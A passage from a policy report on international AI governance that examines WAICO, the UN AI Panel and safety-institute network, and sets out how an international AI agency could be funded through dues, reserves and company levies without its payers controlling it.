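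In February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, but nobody is obliged to contribute. The UN consulted potential contributors when it developed the options, which made sense because the fund cannot exist without them, but this also gave them a chance to influence its design before the Assembly saw it. The Assembly can set up a fund and decide who will run it, but donors would decide how much it has to spend. The WHO's experience suggests that they would also try to choose which countries and projects it supports, unless the rules prevented this from the start.

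The proposal concerns access to AI and includes no authority over the companies that develop it. Even if donors met the target, the fund would do little to oversee those companies, except perhaps by training officials who could oversee them in their own countries.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. For the first year it had little more than a name, a purpose and a host city, Shanghai. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared 15 international AI bodies and agreements in June 2026. They gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and WAICO scored one out of five.

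It has since acquired most of what it lacked, at least on paper. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a founding agreement with rules on voting, membership and finance. Dominica signed on 30 July and seven other countries signed the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, and most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* includes neither the United States nor any member of the European Union.

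The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China was the first to do so, on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Even after the agreement takes effect, WAICO will have no working budget until it adopts financial rules and sets its members' dues.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. A Council of all member states makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a proposal passes with two thirds of the members present and voting, provided two thirds of all members attend the meeting. China has no veto under this rule.

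A small group could nevertheless control WAICO at first. With only three members, two could hold a valid meeting and make decisions without the third. (Magliveras says that one vote in favour would be enough, but two thirds of two votes means both, unless one member abstains.) If all 38 signatories joined, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes, slightly less than half of the membership, could carry a decision if everyone present voted.

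WAICO may take money from members' yearly dues, gifts from other governments and international organisations, gifts from companies and individuals, and income from joint projects. Dues will follow the scale used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which sorts its members into ten classes and has another for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider each country's level of development and ability to pay. China will presumably be in a high class, but the size of its dues is unknown.

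WAICO's rules on gifts are looser than the WHO's. The Council must approve each gift, and a gift must not restrict or distort WAICO's purposes. A company may otherwise give money for any of WAICO's work, which includes coordinating technical standards and matching suppliers of AI with countries that want to buy it. The WHO does not let companies pay for its standards. An AI company could in principle help fund WAICO's work on standards and then sell its products to WAICO's members. The Council could refuse such a gift as a distortion, and it may yet write stricter financial rules.

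China could also have influence through what it provides outside the budget. Veronika Blablová, quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, says that little is known about WAICO's funding, but that President Xi Jinping has promised AI training and seminars for developing countries. If China pays for these programmes directly, it can choose the subjects and the participants, as a donor does with an earmarked grant. Members could then depend on China for the training they joined to get, even if they can outvote it in the Council.

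A member can leave WAICO with a year's notice but still owes any unpaid dues. These terms avoid the kind of legal doubt surrounding Argentina's exit from the WHO. They would not protect WAICO if its host withdrew, which could probably end the organisation in practice.

Guterres attended the signing ceremony. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. WAICO is independent of the UN, but one of its stated aims is to support the UN's work on AI.

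### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments that want to know what advanced AI systems can do have mostly built their own institutes to test them. In November 2024 a group of these governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* calls it one of the most tangible results of the international AI summits. Its members can compare methods and run tests together, which is closer to inspection than anything the UN AI Panel does.

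The network is a partnership between national bodies, and each government pays for its own institute and appoints its head. The network appears to have no compulsory dues or large common budget. Unlike the WHO's polio work, it therefore does not rely on one large donor. But each institute depends on its own government for funding, and that government can change the institute's purpose without asking the other members. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American government turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

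National control makes the institutes easier to hold accountable. A parliament can question the minister responsible for an institute, cut its budget or order an inquiry, so voters have a more direct influence over it than over the World Health Assembly. But only citizens of countries with institutes have this influence. Guey and colleagues class the network as led by the United States and open only to states that share certain values, and they rate its membership as the narrowest of the 15 cases they studied. People elsewhere use the same AI systems, but their governments are not members of the network.

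### Why the United States objects

The United States accepts cooperation between national institutes more readily than a role for the UN. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted on the Panel's 40 members, two of whom are American. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against them. The Associated Press reported that 117 states voted in favour and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

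The objection is to powers the Panel does not have. The Panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or recommend a particular policy, and the Global Dialogue is not a regulator either. The dispute resembles the one over the WHO and lockdowns, in which American officials objected to authority that the final rules did not give the WHO.

But as with the health rules, some earlier drafts went further. According to CADE, a June 2025 draft would have led to a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The July draft replaced this with negotiations on a declaration. The version governments adopted in August calls only for consultations on "common understandings", which will feed into the 2027 review. A defender of the UN can say that governments removed the stronger proposals before anyone had to vote on them, but an American critic can reply that the proposals' supporters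 will have another chance in 2027.

The United States also has a particular interest in keeping decisions national. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so the country would bear much of the cost of rules adopted by an assembly where it has one of 193 votes. Large payers had a similar reason to freeze the WHO's dues. The US motive is inferred from the country's position, and American officials have cited sovereignty and the UN's limits.

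National governments can have considerable authority over AI. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make the American company Anthropic disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days. Tucker and colleagues criticise it because officials imposed and lifted it at their own discretion, without a statutory process. It also affected users in countries whose governments had no part in the decision. Those governments may see the episode as an argument for shared authority over AI, while American officials may conclude that their existing authority is enough.

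The Panel was at work within three weeks of the American vote against it. But the United States owes a larger share of the UN's regular budget than any other country, and the Panel relies on UN staff. The United States can therefore weaken the Panel by paying its dues late or withholding them, without another vote and without singling the Panel out.

### The latest calls for stronger oversight

Proposals for doing more differ mainly in who would act first. A Tech Policy Press proposal would strengthen the existing institutes that test AI and connect the scientific reports that different groups now produce separately. This needs no new treaty. It could also make the Panel less reliant on developers' evidence if the institutes shared their test results with it. However, governments and companies might insist on keeping some results secret.

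*Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* urges foundations to set up a temporary body instead of waiting for governments. Foundations can move much faster than an assembly of 193 states, but they would also choose the first staff and priorities, which governments that took over later might find hard to change. Anamitra Deb, who co-wrote the paper, is a managing director at the Omidyar Network, whose fund already supports the UN AI Panel. If the Omidyar Network also paid for the interim body, the two institutions would share a funder from the beginning.

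Guterres wants governments to take the lead. In Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wants the framework to include all countries and considers international oversight necessary to keep humanity in control of the technology.

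Euronews' summary of the call includes a deadline and a purpose, but no budget or list of powers. A "framework" could be a treaty with inspectors or a non-binding declaration. Magliveras wrote in August that the UN was not discussing a treaty to regulate AI. An inspectorate would need annual funding and a legal right to enter laboratories and see companies' data, and governments would have to agree to provide both.

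The deadline falls in November 2027, during the General Assembly session that is due to review the UN's digital agreement and may decide the Panel's future. Governments could therefore negotiate the framework and the Panel's mandate together. Guterres's term as UN Secretary-General ends before then, on 31 December 2026.

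## How could an AI agency be funded without its payers controlling it?

Anyone who pays for an AI agency gains some power over it. Governments can withhold dues, donors can attach conditions to grants, and AI companies could end up paying the people who inspect them. The agency's founders can limit the harm any one payer could do, mainly by capping each payer's share and building a reserve large enough to replace the biggest payer's contributions for a year or two. The main difficulty is that so much AI development takes place in the United States that a formula charging countries by how much AI they build would leave the agency dependent on one government.

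### What an agency might cost

Proposals for an international AI agency usually describe what it should do but not who would pay for it. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), published by the legal website Lawfare, reviews the budgets of 20 existing organisations to estimate the cost. It uses the WHO as a warning, because donors can withdraw most of its income at any time.

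| Function | Yearly cost | Main difficulty, according to Curl |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million | AI changes too fast to rely on unpaid experts, as the UN's climate panel does |
| Coordinating policy | $50–500 million | Governments may prefer a loose network that they control |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | The few countries that dominate AI hardware have little reason to share control |
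| Managing large-scale risks and crises | $100 million–1 billion | Many harms need specialists from existing bodies |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion | Companies can outspend any group of governments on computing |
| Sharing AI's benefits | $1–10 billion | Some regions first need reliable internet access |

Each range spans a factor of ten because Curl worked from other organisations' budgets, not from a plan for staff and equipment. Curl also doubts that money is the main obstacle to several of these functions. For example, a well-funded scientific panel might still fail to predict what AI will do next.

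A small body can still fail because it lacks a modest sum. Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI, which launched in 2020 with 15 members. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the partnership's founders attracted governments by suggesting that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the substantive work, but other governments found it nearly impossible to send them money because governments cannot easily pay one another. Staff left often. In 2024 the partnership merged with the AI work of the OECD, which charges its mostly rich member countries dues. Brookings advises the founders of any new body to secure guaranteed funding of at least $5–7 million a year for five years.

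Some of Curl's figures are out of date, especially those for joint research. Curl compared the cost of joint research with technology companies' plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. By May 2026, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, a research group. An international laboratory with $10 billion a year, the top of Curl's range, would have about 1% of that. The estimates for advice and standards are probably less out of date, because that work depends more on salaries and travel than on chips. The budgets Curl gives for the British and American testing institutes, £100 million and $10 million, are also from 2024.

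### Curl's five principles

Curl proposes five principles for paying for an AI agency:

- Dues should reflect each member's stake in the agency's work. A joint laboratory, for example, might charge countries according to how many of its researchers they supply.
- The agency should be flexible with members that cannot pay and have penalties for those that will not. During Greece's debt crisis in 2011, CERN, the European physics laboratory, suspended the country's fees for a time instead of expelling it.
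- The agency should be able to carry out its core work even if every voluntary contribution stopped.
- It should have formal rules for earmarked grants.
- It should earn some income of its own. ISO, which publishes technical standards, got nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on their sale.

Curl would also cap each member's dues and suggests keeping votes separate from payments, so that poorer countries have a real say.

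The rule about surviving without voluntary money is the most direct lesson from the WHO. Curl supports it partly with the accusation that the WHO delayed its COVID-19 alarm for fear of losing Chinese contributions. The evidence for that accusation is weak, but the rule doesn't depend on it. An AI agency might have to report that an American or a Chinese company had broken a safety standard, and it could do so more freely if neither government could stop its work by cancelling a grant.

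However, the rule covers only voluntary money. An agency funded entirely by dues would satisfy it but could still collapse if its largest member stopped paying, as the United States did at the WHO. A stricter rule would require the agency to be able to continue its core work after losing all grants and its largest member's dues.

Penalties are unlikely to close that gap. Curl suggests that the agency could suspend a debtor's access to scientific reports, tests of AI models, emergency help or computing power. A country that needs these might then pay, but a government whose own companies build the leading models would lose little. Withholding emergency help could also harm other members if a problem with an AI system spread from the debtor to its neighbours.

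### Rules for accepting grants

For its policy on grants, Curl's plan draws on work by Daugirdas, who studied how the WHO handles voluntary money from its own member states. It has three main elements:

- a minimum number of donors for each project
- a cap on the share of a project's money that any one donor may provide
- a list of the kinds of condition that donors may or may not attach.

Daugirdas offered these as options, though Curl calls them recommendations. Daugirdas thought it was too early to draft detailed rules because outsiders know so little about current practice. On this view, organisations should first disclose the informal rules they already follow.

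Suppose an AI agency wants $10 million in grants to test whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. If it caps each donor's share at 25%, the project needs at least four donors and loses at most $2.5 million if one leaves. Requiring four donors without a cap would work less well, because one government could give $9.7 million and three others $100,000 each. The agency would also need to trace money to its origin, or a donor could exceed the cap by giving through an intermediary. The Gates Foundation, for example, supports the WHO both directly and through Gavi.

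The list of conditions would let donors choose the subject their money funds but not use it to favour themselves. Curl would let a donor restrict a grant to vaccines but not to vaccines made in the donor's own country. The WHO's legal office already screens agreements for unacceptable terms. Some governments have tried to keep their money from going to countries they sanction, and others have asked the WHO to hire their nationals. An AI agency could likewise accept money for tests of cyberattack risks but refuse a condition that exempted the donor's own companies from them.

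None of this would stop a donor from threatening one programme's funding to influence another programme. In 2016 the UN listed the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen among the forces that had committed grave violations against children in war. Saudi Arabia threatened to cut its funding for counterterrorism and humanitarian relief, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon took the coalition off the list. Ban then told reporters that millions of other children would have suffered if countries had stopped funding UN programmes. This is much firmer evidence than the suspicions about the WHO, because Ban himself explained why he gave way.

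A cap on funding for the report itself would have made no difference, because the threat concerned other work. An AI agency would therefore also need to cap each donor's share of its total income, like the 3% limit that M'ikanatha and Welliver proposed for the WHO.

Staff who need a grant for their own project may bend such rules, and Daugirdas adds that those on short contracts may feel less obliged to protect the organisation. An agency could require senior approval for each grant, publish the grant's conditions and the number of donors, and audit grants at random, as the World Bank does with loans. A donor could still state its conditions in private and leave them out of the written agreement.

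Strict rules may reduce the money on offer. Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) describes a study of earmarked funding from 37 donor countries between 1990 and 2020, in which far-right governments gave 30% less than others. It suggests that one reason is that UN organisations accept only certain kinds of project. A donor who dislikes one AI body's rules might also turn to another, such as China's World AI Cooperation Organization, whose rules on company gifts are looser than the WHO's. Daugirdas thinks competition between organisations could raise or lower standards.

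Critics of the WHO's funding tend to overlook that grants can arrive quickly in a crisis and partly offset the loss when a large member withholds its dues. Banning grants would make an agency less vulnerable to donors but more vulnerable to its biggest member.

### How other organisations raise money

Five international organisations show the main alternatives to the WHO's mixture of dues and grants.

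| Organisation | Main source of money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Dues that depend largely on shipping tonnage | A few states with large ship registers pay much of the total |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Dues based on each member's share of trade | One large trader's arrears can force cuts |
| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | Fees for international patents and trademarks | It works only where customers want the service |
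| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Dues, with grants for additional work | Some sensitive work depends on donors |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | A voluntary fund | Donors can let it run down without breaking any obligation |

The IMO, the UN agency for shipping, comes closest to Curl's idea of charging members by their stake. Liberia, which has the largest ship register by tonnage, paid £5.5 million of the £37.5 million in dues for 2025 (Maritimafrica, *Liberia Settles Fully it 2025 IMO Dues*). The IMO collected 99.1% of that year's dues (IMO, *Financial Report and Audited Financial Statements*), one of the best rates in the UN system.

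But a country's tonnage depends on where owners register their ships, which may have little to do with who uses shipping or suffers from its pollution. InfluenceMap (2018), a group that tracks corporate lobbying on climate, found that Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands provided nearly 40% of the IMO's budget over 2013–16, although they produced less than 0.1% of the world's income. In *And we want the IMO to solve climate change?*, Hemmings argues that basing the agency's funding and governance on tonnage has held back its response to climate change.

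The evidence that payment determines policy is mixed. The industry body Shipping Australia (2025) notes that each member has one vote on changes to the IMO's pollution rules, which need a two-thirds majority. Some large payers have also moved from supporting strong measures to resisting them. Shipping Australia lists Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands among the sponsors of a plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. By 2026, the Liberian and Panamanian registers had joined a coalition that wanted the IMO to consider alternatives to its climate plan, according to LISCR, the Liberian register.

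Dues now provide only about half of the IMO's total revenue of £78 million. Most of the rest comes from grants and commercial sales, mainly of publications. The IMO held £77 million in reserves at the end of 2025, but 47% of this was tied to funds and agreements with donors and was not available for general use.

The WTO charges members according to their trade, so it depends less on the United States than the UN does. The American share was about 11% in 2024 (The Daily Star, *US ‘in arrears’ at WTO*), half the country's UN rate. But charging members by trade did not ensure that they paid. Lavanchy (2026), in *Outstanding WTO Members Contributions to the WTO 2025 Budget*, reports that 59 members owed a total of CHF 41.3 million at the end of 2025, about 20% of the yearly budget. The United States owed CHF 22 million of this.

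The WTO then planned to cut its 2026 spending from CHF 204.9 million to CHF 183.4 million, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears*. The cut nearly equalled the American debt. A member responsible for only a ninth of the dues can therefore do visible damage if the organisation has no other money to draw on.

Member governments have less financial leverage over the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) than over the WHO. More than nine tenths of WIPO's income comes from fees, mostly from companies and inventors who want to seek patents in many countries through a single application. Applicants from China, the United States and Japan file well over half of these applications, but they are thousands of separate customers, and no government can cut off most of WIPO's income by withholding dues. An AI agency could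 copy this model only if it sold something companies wanted. A company might value a certificate that let it sell an AI model in every member country, but it would be unlikely to pay voluntarily for an inspection that could delay the model's release.

The IAEA is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Member states' dues pay for its regular budget of more than €400 million a year, and the United States owes about a quarter of them. Voluntary contributions pay for most of its technical help to poorer countries and for some additional inspection work. For example, they covered part of the cost of monitoring Iran's nuclear programme under the 2015 deal. If an AI agency had to raise money for a disputed inspection, donors would have a say in whether the inspection happened.

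Governments do not always pay their dues for verification either. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization runs a global network that detects nuclear explosions. Its *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists the United States among 20 states that had paid only part of their 2025 dues by the end of that year.

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, shows that a scientific body funded by voluntary contributions can run short of money. Its trust fund spent CHF 6.9 million in 2025 but received only CHF 3.8 million, according to IPCC (2026). The fund still had CHF 14.7 million, but if contributions stay at that level and the panel carries out its plans, the money will run out by the end of 2028, before the panel finishes its current set of reports. To keep its spending to CHF 3.8 million a year, the panel would have to hold all its meetings online from 2027 and give up editing,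 translating and printing the new reports.

The UN AI Panel also depends partly on voluntary money. OECD projections suggest that contributions to multilateral development bodies will keep falling if donor governments make the aid cuts they have announced. Voluntary funding suits a new panel that needs to start quickly, but it is a weak basis for work that has to continue for decades.

### A $200 million agency

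Suppose an AI agency costs $200 million a year, which is within Curl's range for enforcing standards and somewhat less than the WTO's approved budget. If every UN member joins and dues cover the whole cost, the agency could divide the bill in at least three ways.

The simplest way to divide an AI agency's dues among its members is to copy the UN scale, on which the WHO also bases its dues. For 2025–27 the scale charges the United States 22%, China 20.004% and Japan 6.930% (The Japan Times, 2024). The American rate is capped, and the United States is the only developed country with such a cap, according to Better World Campaign (2025), which promotes American support for the UN. At the rates in the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses*, Japan would owe $13.9 million of a budget of about $200 million, Germany $11.4 million, the United Kingdom $8.0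 million and France $7.7 million.

The agency could instead charge members by their AI computing capacity (the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems), which would be the AI equivalent of shipping tonnage. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% is in China, and the remaining 18% is in all other countries.

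A third option is to keep the computing formula but limit every member to 22%. The American bill falls from $144 million to $44 million, which leaves $156 million for everyone else. If they divided this by computing capacity, China would owe $56 million, so the cap applies to China too. Each of the two countries then pays $44 million, and the other members pay the remaining $112 million.

| | UN scale | Computing capacity | Computing capacity, capped at 22% |
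|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $44 million | $144 million | $44 million |
| China | $40 million | $20 million | $44 million |
| All other members | $116 million | $36 million | $112 million |
| Yearly gap if the largest payer leaves | $44 million | $144 million | $44 million |
| Reserve needed to cover two years | $88 million | $288 million | $88 million |

The computing formula seems fairer in one respect, because the countries with the most AI to inspect would pay for most of the inspection. But it would more than triple both the American share and the reserve needed to survive an American withdrawal. The United States would probably also have the strongest reasons to object to the agency's findings, since many of the inspected companies would be American.

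The cap removes most of this danger, but only by defeating the formula's purpose. The two largest payers would owe close to their shares under the UN scale, and the other members, with 18% of the computing capacity, would pay 56% of the bill. A cap of 10% would reduce the yearly gap to $20 million and the two-year reserve to $40 million, but the other members would pay 80%. They might refuse, or insist on a smaller agency.

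Computing capacity also measures only one kind of stake in AI. A country with no large data centres may still face AI-assisted cyberattacks or lose jobs to AI, just as a country with no merchant fleet may suffer from an oil spill. Such a country has a strong interest in the agency, even though the formula would charge it almost nothing.

Members would also argue about how to measure each country's computing capacity. If it were measured by location, China would owe about $20 million. If it were measured by ownership, China would owe about $10 million, because Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which could make up roughly a third of China's total. An older dataset, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), puts China's share of the computing performance it covers at 15%, which would raise the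 dues to $30 million. Tying dues to computing capacity would also give governments a financial reason to under-report their chips, which might be a problem for an agency that needed honest figures for safety purposes.

### What a reserve can do

If the United States left and the agency had no reserve, the remaining members would have to pay 28% more under the UN scale to keep the agency's budget intact. Under the uncapped computing formula, they would have to pay about three and a half times as much, which they would almost certainly refuse to do. A reserve would give them time to agree on higher dues or an orderly reduction in the agency's work.

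Two years of cover is not excessive. The United States is responsible for 22% of members' dues to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). By 31 May 2026 it owed about 2.4 times its yearly bill, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). That included its 2026 dues, which it might still have paid later in the year.

China, which owes 20%, had not paid its 2026 dues by that date either, though it had no debt from earlier years. An organisation can therefore be waiting for 42% of its dues almost halfway through the year even if no member has left. For the $200 million agency under the UN scale, that would be $84 million, nearly the whole two-year reserve. The agency would need some cash to cover late payments as well as savings in case a member withdraws.

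The UN itself keeps a much smaller reserve. Its rules set the working capital fund at $250 million for 2025, which would cover the American share of the regular budget, $707 million, for about four months.

If members paid an additional 10% a year, or $20 million, the agency would need more than four years to collect $88 million for its reserve and more than 14 years to collect $288 million. It would be least protected in its first years, when governments were still testing how much they could pressure it. The founders could avoid this by paying into the reserve before the agency opened, or by letting the agency grow only as fast as its savings.

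Spending cuts can make a reserve last longer. If the agency cut its budget by about 10%, as the WTO planned to, it would save some $21 million a year. The two-year reserve would then need to be about $46 million instead of $88 million under the UN scale, but still about $246 million under the computing formula.

The founding agreement should also state that members cannot reclaim their contributions to the reserve. Otherwise the largest payer could ask for its money back when it left. Under the computing formula, the United States would have contributed 72% of the reserve, and a refund would leave the agency with only $81 million of the $288 million it needed.

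With a reserve, the agency could stay open for more than a few months if its largest payer stopped paying, and its head could publish an unwelcome finding without having to lay off staff immediately. The payer would still have influence, because staff would know that the reserve would run out.

### Charging AI companies

AI companies could fund the agency through inspection fees or a general levy. Curl estimates that about 45 companies have the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind many AI products. If each paid roughly $200,000 a year for an audit, the agency would receive $9 million (Curl rounds this to $10 million), which is less than 5% of a $200 million budget.

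Companies could afford much more. To cover the whole $200 million budget, the 45 companies would have to pay an average of $4.4 million each, about twice what Curl says listed American companies spend complying with one financial reporting law. The budget would equal 0.02% of the world's AI capital spending, at $1 trillion a year.

An equal charge would be unfair to smaller developers, so governments might prefer a levy based on computing capacity. But that would have the same problem as the computing formula. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. These five would owe $142 million of the $200 million, an average of $28 million each. All five are American, so Congress could forbid them to pay by passing a single law. A levy on companies would make the agency less dependent on the American budget, but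 the agency would still need the American government's consent.

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which compensate people for losses from tanker spills, are a treaty precedent for charging companies directly. According to IOPC Funds (2025), the main fund collects contributions from any company or other body that received more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member state during a year. Governments report the quantities, and the fund bills the companies. An AI treaty could similarly set a threshold for computing capacity, which would spare universities and small firms.

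The oil funds rely on governments to report honestly, and an AI levy would too. Unlike an inspectorate, the funds compensate victims after an accident and do not judge whether the companies that pay them are safe. They have no inspectors for an oil company to influence, whereas an AI company that paid for its own inspection might gain a great deal by influencing its inspectors.

How companies pay an AI agency affects how much control they could gain over it. Bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their bonds, and an issuer that disliked a rating could hire a competitor. An AI agency would face similar pressure if companies could choose between several approved inspectors, or if it charged only for inspections that ended in approval. It would face less pressure if the law required every large developer to pay whether or not it passed inspection, and if the agency's staff decided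 whom to inspect and when.

A company that gives voluntarily can choose what to support and when to stop, but a compulsory levy removes both choices. The levy could go into a common pool, with member states setting the budget, so that no inspector's salary depended on a particular company. Any fines should go elsewhere, or the agency would have a financial reason to find companies at fault.

If the levy is a fixed charge on each unit of computing capacity, the agency's income would grow with the industry, and it would lose money if governments took its advice to slow the building of data centres. Member states can avoid this by fixing the total first and then dividing it among companies in proportion to their computing capacity. If the industry shrank by half, each company would pay twice as much per chip, and the agency's income would stay the same.

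The agency would lose income from even a well-designed levy if the largest companies moved or refused to pay, so it may be safer to use the levy for the reserve than for salaries. A levy of $20 million a year would fill an $88 million reserve in less than five years without raising members' dues. If the companies or their government later stopped the payments, the agency would still have the money already collected.

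## How far do the WHO's lessons on accountability and sovereignty apply to AI?

An AI agency could copy the WHO's practice of naming its donors, and it would have even more reason than the WHO to limit funding from companies. The lessons from the dispute over sovereignty are harder to apply. The WHO could truthfully tell its critics that it had no power to order lockdowns, but an agency that inspected laboratories or stopped companies from training AI models would have power inside countries. It would also need the consent of the United States and probably China, whereas the WHO has carried on without the United States.

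### Where health and AI differ

During COVID-19 the WHO could warn governments but had little power to make them act, as *What's the ideal World Health Organization (WHO)?* points out. Some proposals for AI would give regulators much stronger powers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, and it has drafted a treaty to prevent this. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve large training runs, and a technical body could pause them. The treaty would ban any run using more than about a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4 (2023). Anyone with a cluster of AI chips worth more than roughly $500,000 would have to move it to a monitored site.

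Under other proposals, governments would give up much less sovereignty. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), two academics who were involved in the UN's advisory body on AI call for an agency that would collect evidence, support common safety tests and help governments train regulators, but would not license every model. A government would give up about as much sovereignty by joining this agency as it does by joining the WHO, so the WHO is a fair comparison here, though not for the agency MIRI proposes.

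AI development is also far more concentrated than disease. When the United States rejected the amended Health Regulations, other countries could still report outbreaks to one another. But most AI computing capacity is in the United States, so a safety limit that the American government rejected would not cover most of the capacity it was meant for. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), an article from the conservative think tank AEI, predicts that UN resolutions on AI would be "effectively impotent" if the United States or China pulled back. The prediction seems right for limits on AI development but too strong for scientific advice, since the UN AI Panel published its first report after the United States had voted against its members.

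Inspecting AI would be easier than monitoring outbreaks in one way. An outbreak can start in any village, but according to MIRI, most AI chips are designed by Nvidia and manufactured by TSMC, using machines from ASML. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency to monitor national AI rules, backed by an agreement to control the spread of advanced chips. The agreement could put pressure on countries that import chips, but little on the United States, whose companies design most of them.

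Governments' incentives may also differ between AI and health, since many countries expect to gain from faster AI development but hardly any gain from an epidemic. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that AI's geopolitical benefits could make states reluctant to regulate it properly.

The companies are also far richer than the agency would be. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune (November 2026), about four times the WHO's base budget for two years. At that rate, Anthropic would take in the yearly budget of a $200 million agency in little more than a day. Drug companies are also much richer than the WHO, but national regulators usually decide whether they can sell a medicine. An AI inspectorate might decide whether a company could release its main product, so the company would have a much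 stronger reason to influence it, for instance by hiring away its best inspectors.

In January 2020 the WHO needed information from a government, whereas an AI agency would mostly need it from companies, which treaties don't normally bind directly. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, noted a similar problem in a draft of the pandemic agreement, which did not explain how manufacturers would be persuaded to join the system for sharing pathogens and vaccines. Governments would probably have to pass laws requiring AI companies to admit inspectors, so the agency would depend on governments both to sign the treaty and to enforce those laws.

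### Publish donors, amounts and conditions

The WHO lists what each donor gives, and much of the research on its funding depends on those lists. Nobody could do similar research on the UN AI Panel, which has named its four funders but has not disclosed how much each gave.

Lists of donors do not show how the money is spent. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, who supports the American withdrawal from the WHO, complained in The Ripon Forum in 2025 that recent WHO budgets no longer make clear how much goes to infectious disease, so he had to rely on an article more than a decade old. Third World Network (2025), which wants a stronger WHO, also found the WHO's programme descriptions vague and convoluted. An AI agency should therefore publish its spending by subject as well as by donor, in categories that stay the same from one budget to the next.

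It would cost the agency little to name its donors, and critics with very different politics would welcome it. ICLE, the think tank behind Morris and colleagues' attack on the WHO, also asks for more transparency. Most of the WHO Foundation's money comes from anonymous donors, so the agency might lose some private donors who want to stay anonymous. But the WHO itself names its donors and still gets most of its income from them, so the loss would probably be small.

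Security agencies would have a better objection. If a government paid to test whether AI models could attack its power grid, the wording of the grant might reveal a weakness in the grid. The agency could publish the donor, the amount and a general description, and show the full conditions to a committee of member states. It should keep such exceptions few, because outsiders may be unable to check its findings, which gives them more reason to want to know who paid for the tests. Under MIRI's draft, for example, the details of model tests would be secret by default.

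Disclosure alone does not reduce a donor's influence. The WHO's public accounts show that the United States earmarked all of its voluntary contributions in 2024, but the WHO could still spend that money only on the purposes the United States had specified.

### Keep regulated companies from funding or steering the agency

The WHO does not let companies fund its work on standards, and an AI agency could adopt the same rule. It would also need to deal with foundations that have ties to companies. Third World Network objects that the WHO treats the Novo Nordisk Foundation as a philanthropic donor despite its corporate links. The WHO can reclassify a foundation that a company controls, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. OpenAI is a close parallel, because its 2025 restructuring left the company under the control of a charitable foundation. An AI agency's rule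 should cover foundations that control companies as well as those controlled by companies, and perhaps also foundations that hold large investments in AI developers.

Refusing gifts need not mean refusing all company money, since the agency could still charge a compulsory levy.

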